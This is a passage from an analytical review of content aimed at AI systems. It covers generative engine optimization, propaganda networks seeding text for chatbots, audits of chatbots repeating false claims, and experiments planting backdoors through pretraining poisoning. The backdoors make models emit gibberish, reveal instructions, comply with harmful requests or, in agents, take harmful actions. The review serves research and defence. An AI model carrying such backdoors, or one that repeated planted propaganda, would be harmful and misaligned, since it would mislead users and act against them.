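Graphite argues that the number of new machine-written articles plateaued because they rank poorly in search. It bases this on *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, for which it collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector classed 14% of the articles as machine-written, but only 7% of those in first place. In pairs of one human-written and one machine-written page for the same search term, the human-written page tended to rank higher.

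The detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles and misses 0.6% of machine-written ones. Correcting for these errors lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%, which makes the disadvantage at the top look larger.

Graphite also contrasts the 14% with the share of new articles that models write, which is half. That comparison is misleading because Google's results include articles of all ages. If half of the ranked articles were older than ChatGPT and models had written 40% of the rest, machine-written articles would make up 20% of the results from a search engine with no preference. The true penalty could therefore be much smaller than the contrast suggests. The difference in rank is better evidence, but links may explain it more than machine writing does, since machine-written pages are most common on sites that few others link to.

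Bing hardly seems to penalise sites that are mostly machine-written. *DeGenTWeb* searched it for 10,000 how-to titles in 2025 and found that 13.6% of the sites it could classify in the top 20 results were of this kind. Their median rank was 12, compared with 11 for other sites, and at least one appeared in the top ten for 44% of searches. A smaller, earlier study, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* by He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025), put the share at 10% and found no significant difference in rank. But neither study could detect sites that Bing had demoted below the twentieth result, and Google matters much more to most publishers.

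Graphite may be right about publishers who pay to have drafts checked. A company that pays someone $20 to check each draft needs about 2,000 visits to break even, while a content farm that checks nothing needs ten, so poor ranking could easily put off the first but not the second. That would fit both the plateau and the growing lists of farms. Everyone who wanted to switch to machine writing may also have done so by early 2025. Or the number of machine-written articles may have kept growing while their share stayed constant, because human output grew too. Graphite calls its explanation a hypothesis, and nobody seems to have tested it by following publishers before and after they lost their ranking.

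### Writing for AI answers

Some publishers now write for AI search engines. *GEO* (Aggarwal et al., 2024) introduced generative engine optimization and a benchmark for it. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) explains that the benchmark measures how much of an answer draws on a given page. If 30 of an answer's 100 words are in sentences that cite the page, the page's word share is 30%. A second measure gives more weight to sentences near the top of the answer, and a third combines the two.

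Traditional search optimization aims for a high place in a list of links, and the publisher benefits when someone clicks. An AI system reads several pages and writes one answer, so a publisher can succeed without anyone visiting its site. The kind of writing that works also differs. In one test, the old technique of stuffing a page with search terms scored 20.7 for overall visibility, while *AgenticGEO* (2026), a system that evolves its own rewriting strategies, scored 25.5. The test used openly available models as stand-ins for commercial search products.

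In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test. They invented 80 brands and put six versions of each brand's product online, with the same specifications and nearly the same price. They kept the original description and customer reviews for one version and rewrote each of the other five using a different optimization method. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six web addresses and asked for a ranking.

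A method called CORE got 76% of brands ranked first on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% expected by chance. CORE asks a model to rank the products, compares the result with the desired ranking, and revises the text to bring the two closer. For products that weren't yet ranked first, the researchers also gave CORE ChatGPT's own rankings, so the ChatGPT figure is inflated. They didn't do this with Gemini's or Grok's rankings. The other four methods, including *AgenticGEO*, did far worse.

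These results don't show that a page can get into search results, because the systems were given the addresses and had to open every page. Kong and colleagues note that in earlier work with a simulated search process, some gains disappeared before the answer stage. CORE's success rate on ChatGPT also varied between 74% and 94% depending on the order of the addresses. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, usually ranked CORE's version last, so a trick that works on one model can evidently hurt on another.

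Some of the methods are dishonest. All five rewrote the customer reviews, which would be forgery on a real shop's page. One method, from Aggarwal and colleagues, adds statistics to a text. The model that applied it had no new data, and an automatic checker flagged all 80 of its descriptions for numbers that the specifications contradicted or didn't support.

*Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) proposes that tests of optimization also measure whether the AI system's answers get worse. Kong and colleagues couldn't measure this, because their six products were practically the same and no choice among them was wrong. Measuring it would help separate honest optimization from adversarial optimization. For example, a clearer description of a good fungicide helps the gardener, but the same technique could put a useless one first.

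There seems to be no independent estimate of how much companies spend on writing for AI search. Agencies that sell the service have an interest in making the market look large, so their totals would be weak evidence.

### How often AI search cites machine-written pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram's detector classified about 16% of those as machine-written.

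The reported share of machine-written sources is 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is too low because its denominator includes sources that the researchers couldn't read. Assuming they could read the same proportion of ChatGPT's sources as of the whole set, its share is about 10%. The paper says that environmental questions drew the most machine-written sources, but in its own figures health ranks first, at 16.3% compared with 13.3% for the environment.

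The overall 16% is probably an underestimate. The detector missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had exposed as machine-written. If it missed the same proportion among the cited sources, the true share would be about 23%. That estimate is too high if some of the 105 articles had human authors, which is possible.

Most of the machine-written sources come from obscure websites. The 25 most-cited domains, led by Wikipedia, supplied only 2.9% of them, and two-thirds of the domains with any such source had just one. Blocking a few bad sites would therefore achieve little. The audit didn't cover the accuracy or purpose of the cited pages.

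### If human visitors disappear

Publishers complain that AI answers take their traffic and income, because readers no longer need to click, as Fortune (2025) reports. How far visits to content farms have fallen is unknown. If they do fall, the sum predicts different outcomes for different owners. AI systems don't buy anything from advertisers, so a farm that lives on ads should shrink. Others gain from the mention itself:

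profit = visits × revenue per visit + gain from AI mentions − cost of writing and hosting.

Suppose a fungicide maker publishes 100 pages at ten cents each, and the resulting AI recommendations bring in one extra sale with a $20 profit. That profit is twice what the pages cost, even if no human visits them. The same calculation applies to people who sell political messages or links.

There are some signs that content farms are starting to write for AI search. Jordaan reports that the French sites target it as well as Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on phones. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has drawn on American political sites posing as local news, while Google's products avoided promoting them. But NewsGuard was still finding hundreds of new farms a month in early 2026, many of them dependent on ads,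 so human traffic evidently still paid. Determining whether owners are changing their business or just adding AI search as another target would require income records from advertising networks.

Such a shift would matter for training data even if the total number of machine-written pages fell. Publishers who depend on ad revenue have little reason to allow AI crawlers, while sellers who want AI models to recommend them have good reason to. A growing share of the pages still open to AI developers would therefore come from people who want to influence what the models say.

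## What audits show about campaigns aimed at AI systems

Some people who publish pages to influence AI models work for governments, and others want to damage the models. Investigators have traced specific websites to several of these campaigns, so auditors can look for text from those sites in chatbot answers and in training data. Chatbots repeated false or contested claims in 5% of answers in one audit and 71% in another. Most of these chatbots could search the web, so the rates are weak evidence of what models learn in training.

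### The Pravda network

The largest known campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that only republish pro-Kremlin news. VIGINUM, the French government's watchdog on foreign disinformation, exposed it in 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on the company in 2025, but the sites kept publishing. The operators translate articles from Russian state media and posts from Telegram channels into more than 80 languages and spread them over more than 150 sites, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. NewsGuard counted 370 sites in April 2026, 286 of them active, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda*.

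Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. That number appears to come from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), which projected it from a sample. The project's researchers recorded what ten of the network's 97 sites published over 48 hours in early 2025, an average of 213 articles per site, and scaled that up to all 97 sites and a full year.

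More than half of the articles in that sample came from a single Serbian-language site, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million articles a year. But the sample also missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The project therefore considers its figure too low, which is probably right, but the figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

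Hardly anyone reads these articles. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024. At the next month's publishing rate, that is more than 50 new articles per visit. The sites had no search function, and scrolling often failed. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles were probably meant for machines. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for putting large amounts of text online so that language models absorb and repeat it.

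It also considered whether the operators want other websites to pick up their articles, or want people to see the same claim in many places, since repetition makes a claim seem truer. A contractor paid by volume would also have little reason to care whether the sites were pleasant to use.

Some evidence of intent is more direct. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Leaked documents describe a plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war's origins and NATO's role, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*. So Russian propagandists want to influence AI systems, but this is weaker evidence of why Tigerweb built these sites.

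### The Hanover Institute and Poison Fountain

The Israeli government has paid for a smaller and more polished campaign. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports, totaling more than 560,000 words, between 6 and 14 August 2026, according to *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), which draws on a Guardian investigation. The Pravda network publishes that many articles in about 20 minutes, but Hanover's reports average about 4,500 words and cite sources such as the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International.

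The institute has no known address, named researchers or legal existence. Piro, a New York media company, registered the institute's site with the US Justice Department as material it distributes for Israel. Most of the site's headlines are questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel is carrying out a genocide in Gaza.

This is a harder case than the Pravda network because many of the individual statements may well be accurate. For example, 20 of the reports answer accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court has issued a final verdict. The reports still fit the definition of adversarial content because they present a government's case as independent research, and a user who asked for a neutral answer would want to know who paid for the reports.

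Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) puts the cost of Israel's campaign at $100,000. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), Israel also hired a firm run by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, partly to influence ChatGPT's answers, and Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have all cited material from these efforts. Yet in a Hebrew article, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026), Wullman reports that officials admit the results are far from impressive. Both reports could be right, because a chatbot can cite a page in answering one question without changing its answers to any others. No audit seems to have measured how often such campaigns change chatbots' answers.

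Poison Fountain, a project started in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI crawlers faulty computer code, Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of them told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies.

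Nobody outside the project knows how many site owners joined in, or whether developers' filters simply remove the code. Auditors would also struggle to detect an effect. They can test for propaganda by asking a model about a particular claim, but a model could write slightly worse code for many reasons.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

For NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, on false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Sadeghi and Blachez describe this as an infiltration of "retrieved data", but some press coverage presented it as a finding about training, as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

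*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower rates than NewsGuard. The study appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in October 2025, but the researchers ran the test on 22 April, about six weeks after NewsGuard published its results. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

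Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Another five concerned obscure claims from Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The remaining three concerned well-known claims that journalists had already debunked, and no answer to those three linked to a Pravda site.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to "data voids", topics that reputable sources hardly cover, so a chatbot that searches for them finds mostly propaganda. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its links should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions.

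This is a good explanation of the links, but it doesn't rule out a successful campaign. The researchers doubt that Pravda targets voids, because it copies everything regardless of what other media cover. Even so, a network that republishes thousands of articles a day will fill many voids without aiming at any of them, and the effect on the chatbot would be the same as if it had targeted them.

The explanation also covers few of the false answers. Judging by the published percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21, and it never linked to a Pravda site. It may have relied on other websites or on something it learned in training, or it may have made the answers up. The researchers consider this last possibility unlikely, because several chatbots answered the same questions incorrectly and none made up web addresses. Asking Gemini again with web search switched off would have helped show whether the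 false answers came from other websites or from training.

NewsGuard's higher rate of 33% probably has more to do with which chatbots it tested than with how obscure its questions were, since ten of the 13 questions in the second audit were obscure too. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, and rates vary widely between products. Even among the four in the second audit, Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, or more than a quarter of its own answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none.

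The wording of prompts probably matters as well. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used prompts designed to get around safety filters, counted some answers that flagged a claim as false, and didn't publish its full list of prompts. A later audit illustrates NewsGuard's method. *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, April 2026) found that the French company Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about the war in Iran 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*, the audit tested ten claims, each with a neutral question, a leading question that treated the claim as fact, and a malicious request. That seems to make 30 answers per language, so the gap between English and French is two answers.

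Neutral questions are a much better test of propaganda's influence on a chatbot than malicious requests, because a chatbot that complies with a malicious request might also comply if the user had just invented the false claim. Chatbots sometimes fail on neutral questions too. In spring 2026, NewsGuard asked Claude a neutral question about Chinese oil deals and got a false answer that cited a Pravda site.

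The second audit's 5% figure isn't very precise either. Except for Gemini, the chatbots almost always gave the same verdict when asked the same question again, so the 416 answers provide little more information than 52 would, one per chatbot and question.

### Audits from 2026

The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the foundation's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim.

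A rate of one in six is worse than it sounds because the claims were lurid, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. But several of the models were small or old. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model that only developers could access, and Mistral replied that Demos had tested a raw model without the safeguards of its finished product. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, writes in *AI Manipulation* that the results are based on 3,000 answers. Miller also says this kind of manipulation works through the live web and doesn't change the model itself.

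The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites for their risk of spreading disinformation. GDI chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore, such as a false claim that Russia had captured a Ukrainian village. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

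Of the answers that repeated the claim, 60% of Claude's and 20% of Mistral's also flagged or contradicted it. Across all 128 answers, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%. Mistral was also inconsistent, with answers that ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes over eight attempts at the question about the village.

| Audit | Questions | Models | Result | Route |
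| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories from the Pravda network | 10 | Repeated in 33% of answers | Retrieval, by NewsGuard's own account |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 Kremlin claims, mostly obscure | 4 | Supported in 5%, Pravda links in 8% | Links show retrieval, false answers could be either |
| Nilsson-Julien on Demos | 50 claims from one organisation | 5 | Served propaganda in 16.6% | Retrieval |
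| GDI | Claims that mainstream media ignore | 2 | Repeated in 70% and 71% | Retrieval |
| Desmarais on the Estonian test | 75 questions on Russian talking points | 60 | All four Mistral models scored below 40% | Not separated |

Two further audits looked at which sources chatbots cite, so they also measure only retrieval. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. Nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give European users access to content from outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

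Counting the links cited in an AI system's answers can miss many of the sources behind them. In GDI's test, Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out where the claims came from.

Like the false answers that Alyukov and colleagues found, low scores on the Estonian test could come from training or retrieval. The Institute of the Estonian Language scored each answer from 1 (spreads false or misleading claims) to 5 (balanced). Its questions covered familiar talking points, such as the claim that NATO broke a promise not to expand east. Politicians and commentators have argued about that claim for decades, so a poor score can't be traced to any particular campaign.

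GDI's results suggest that blocking the offending sites may not be enough to fix bad retrieval. GDI gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. A test with 34 answers could easily miss a moderate improvement. Still, the claims evidently also reached Claude through other websites, and a blocklist has to keep adding those.

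### What has reached training data

The main evidence on training comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026. It checked whether Common Crawl had saved pages from several state campaigns, and whether a language model could reproduce them.

For the second test, they used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion weights and no post-training. They gave it the opening of an article and compared its continuation with the original. This doesn't work well on chatbots, because post-training hides much of what the underlying model has memorized.

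In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab thinks the crawler probably began ranking the site as more valuable, which would fit Common Crawl's preference for well-linked domains. Even if a single monthly crawl contained all 40,000 pages, they would make up only about 20 of every million pages in it. Their share of the text on an obscure claim about Ukraine could be far higher, so DFRLab expects them to skew future models' answers on such topics.

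That expectation is plausible but untested. Llama's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda text existed, so we would learn very little from testing whether the model can recite Pravda articles. Even Olmo 3's training data, which include web pages up to December 2024, can contain only a small amount of text from the English site. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model, but that is a different task from changing a model's account of a war.

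It was easier to test whether older propaganda had entered training data. In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article falsely claiming that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl saved the article at least 17 times that year. Llama reproduced it almost word for word, which is strong evidence that the text was in Meta's training data.

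DFRLab's test is weaker evidence about how the RT article got into Meta's training data. DFRLab credits repeated captures of the page, but Meta removes duplicates before training, so the 17 copies should mostly have been reduced to one. Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so copies or long quotations on other websites are at least as likely an explanation. One article also isn't enough to estimate how often propaganda gets in. Judging whether it gets in unusually easily would require the same test on many RT articles and on ordinary news stories of similar age and popularity.

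Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian campaign, had a site called Reliable Russian News. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023, but the researchers couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of the text. DFRLab concludes that the campaign has made little progress in compromising models. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, but a model can also train on a page without being able to reproduce it, especially if the page appears only once in the training data. This test can't show whether Meta discarded the pages or Llama trained on them without memorizing them.

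Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, failed because its sites load their text through scripts. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so the archive saved empty pages. Press releases on the same domains were ordinary text, and Llama reproduced one almost perfectly, an advertisement for a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War. Llama also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from commercial announcements by related firms. Companies send press releases to many websites at once, so these texts, too, may have come from other sites.

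The archive counts miss Pravda material repeated on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how Wikipedia contributors have used Pravda sites as sources, and many developers train on Wikipedia. A developer who removed every page from Pravda sites would still keep any claim that an editor had copied into a Wikipedia article.

### Testing whether training changed the answers

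DFRLab's audit covers whether pages were saved and whether a model can recite an article, but not whether the model's answers changed. When Llama recites the RT article, it is continuing a text, as it might continue a fairy tale. A chatbot built on the same model could still reject the article's claim when asked about it. Conversely, a model trained on a false claim in many different wordings may be more likely to affirm it, even if it can't recite any of them.

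Common Crawl's patchy coverage of the Pravda site would allow a better test of whether models pick up the site's false claims in training. The site has grown much faster than the archived part of it, so many articles are missing from the archive. Researchers could collect false claims that appear only on that site, some from archived pages and some from pages the crawler missed. They could then ask a model trained on crawls from 2025 about both sets, with web search switched off. If its answers supported the claims from archived pages more often, training would be the likely cause. Asking an older model the same questions would show whether one set of claims sounds more plausible.

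This would require an open model with recent web data, and preferably a public training corpus, so researchers could confirm which pages survived filtering. It would also be hard to find enough claims that no other site had copied. The same design wouldn't work for the Hanover Institute, because newspapers and government spokespeople make many of the same arguments, and researchers couldn't tell from a model's answer which source it had learned from.

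## What controlled experiments show about poisoned pretraining data

Auditors struggle to tell what a model learned in training from what it just retrieved from the web. Controlled experiments avoid this problem. Researchers train one model on a corpus with planted text and a matching model without it, then compare the two with web search turned off. They know exactly what text they planted and can vary the amount. However, every comparison requires new models, which limits the scale of these experiments because nobody can afford to train dozens of the largest models.

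### Getting in and staying in

Early research examined whether outsiders could get any content into a large training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets that were distributed as lists of web addresses, so each user had to download the images themselves. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone who bought them could choose what later users downloaded from those addresses. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, or about 41,000 images in the smaller one.

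The researchers bought a few expired web addresses, served only error messages from them, and counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added integrity checks, which show whether a file has changed since the dataset listed it.

The $60 figure doesn't apply to Common Crawl, because it stores the pages themselves. The team's other finding better matches how language models get their text. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a predictable schedule, and a false edit made just before the copying stays in that copy even if an editor undoes it minutes later. The team conservatively estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia could be poisoned this way.

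Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, then tested whether planted text still affects a model after post-training. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were planted. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, reveal its private instructions or comply with harmful requests when given a cue. The fourth was meant to make the model prefer one product to another, or state a false fact, to any user without a cue.

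Three of the four effects were still measurable after ordinary post-training on clean data. Compliance with harmful requests was not, although the cue for it still often produced garbled answers. The gibberish backdoor, the simplest of the four, survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data, or a million tokens, was planted.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could plausibly poison 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source corpus, and the 6.5% of it that was vulnerable comes to a little under 0.3% of the corpus. But an attacker would have to alter every vulnerable article to reach that figure, and Wikipedia's share has since fallen. Graf and colleagues report that it accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, so the same edits would reach about 0.004%. If poisoning required a fixed share of the data, the growth of training corpora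 would be a fairly good defence.

### The same 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption and is the source of the 250-document figure that DFRLab cites. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens.

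The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions. They ran every combination three times because training results vary by chance. The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish on cue, which they measured by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 10 means the next token is, on average, as hard to guess as a draw from ten equally likely tokens. If the cue raises perplexity by 50, the output is visibly broken.

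With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The backdoor failed with 100 documents. When it worked, it took hold at similar points in training across model sizes, after the models had trained on similar numbers of planted documents.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their share of the corpus is

share = planted tokens / all tokens,

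which for the largest model is 420,000 / 260,000,000,000, or 0.00016%. The last column of the table gives the number of documents an attacker would have needed if 0.1% really were the requirement.

| Model size | Corpus (20 tokens per parameter) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
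| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If an attack requires a fixed share of the corpus, the attacker needs 22 times as many poisoned documents in the last row as in the first. If it requires a fixed number, the attacker needs no more documents for a bigger corpus, which also draws on more pages where they could be placed. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, contrary to what people had assumed.

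### Why more clean text doesn't wash it out

Dilution works when clean text counteracts the planted effect. A backdoor's cue hardly ever appears in clean text, which probably explains the result. Each planted document moves the weights a little towards the behaviour, and a billion tokens of unrelated text contain nothing that counteracts it. Souly and colleagues didn't establish the mechanism, but they suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on planted text, because packing many planted documents into the same update made each one less effective.

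Larger models learn more from each example, and in the main comparison they were also trained on more data, so their faster learning could have hidden some dilution of the poison by clean text. The runs with half and double the data are decent evidence against dilution. When a 600-million-parameter model was trained with 250 planted documents among 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, the backdoor worked about equally well each time. These runs cover only a fourfold range of data, though, and only the two smaller model sizes.

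The team also tested a wider range of planted shares, from 0.1% to 5%, though less directly, by resuming the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the cue was supposed to make the model switch from English to German. Success again depended on how many planted examples the model had seen, and hardly on their share.

The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team fitted the formula

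success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples takes only about five more poisoned ones for the same success rate. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact number means little.

### How long the effect lasts

Gibberish and sudden switches to German are low-stakes behaviours, and they were easy to measure partly because they are so crude. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. That test lasted at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

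This forgetting raises doubt about whether the count stays constant in much larger corpora. In the experiment's largest corpus, 260 billion tokens, 250 randomly placed documents turn up about once every billion tokens. In Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, they would turn up about once every 24 billion, a gap several times longer than the whole forgetting test. If a model forgets more between two planted documents than it learns from each, the required number would start to rise with the size of the corpus. To cover even Olmo 3, the finding would have to hold over a further 23-fold increase in corpus size, roughly the range already tested.

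Post-training weakened the backdoors too. Souly and colleagues simulated it with examples in which the model answers German questions in English, and the attack's success rate on the 6.9-billion-parameter model fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. The test favoured the defence because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose such examples on purpose. Still, Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. Some later work cites their paper as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, but that evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues.

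### Where the share still matters

Dilution does weaken some kinds of learning. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both corpora, some once and others up to 256 times. Models trained on the larger corpus memorized the inserted texts less well. Models also tended to forget texts that appeared only early in training.

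This seems to conflict with the results of Souly and colleagues, even though the difference in corpus size is similar, fivefold here and fourfold there. The most likely reason is that the models were learning different things. All 250 backdoor documents teach one crude rule, with a cue that appears in no other text. A biography consists of many details in common words, and training on unrelated text keeps shifting the weights for those words in other directions. Adding both kinds of text to the training data of the same models would test this explanation, but apparently nobody has done so.

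Damage to a model's general quality also depends on the share. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the measure is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

Δ = P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1.

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity from the clean model to the poisoned one, so an increase from 10.0 to 10.2 is a Δ of 2%. In the training runs, Δ followed an approximate power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where ε is the planted share of the training data and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The values of C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

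The exponent a determines how much dilution helps. In the simplest theory, it would be 2. A fully trained clean model is at a minimum of the error, and near that minimum the error rises with the square of the distance the weights move. Poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter.

The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues prove that no theory this smooth can produce such exponents. They attribute the fractional values to rare but informative examples. Limiting the influence of extreme examples protects a learner against poison but also loses real information, and the best compromise depends on how much poison there is.

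The researchers can solve a simplified version of this exactly, using a number q that is larger when extreme examples are rarer. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters keeps pace with the amount of data, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the planted share to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. More clean text helps in both cases. The link from this model to real language models rests on an assumption about how those models train, which the researchers support only with numerical evidence.

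People who want to make models worse in general, as Poison Fountain's organisers do, would therefore have to add more poisoned data as training corpora grow. Faulty code for one narrow task might be an exception, if it behaves more like a backdoor.

False beliefs probably lie somewhere between these cases, because clean text contradicts many planted claims but few of those that fill data voids. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million tokens to plant answers to 100 comparisons, such as which of two products is better. If they divided the text evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, more than twice as many as the 250-document backdoor used. They tested the model on reworded versions of the questions in the planted text, and they didn't try smaller amounts of text. Their experiment shows that planted text can shift what a model asserts, but it provides little evidence of how much text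 is needed. The belief-shifting experiments of Graf and colleagues address that question more directly.

### Planting an action in an agent

Poisoning an agent, a model that can act by running commands on a computer, could do much more harm than making a chatbot produce gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They planted text only in the pretraining data, then turned each model into an agent through three stages of clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent take a harmful action, chosen by the attacker, on the user's machine.

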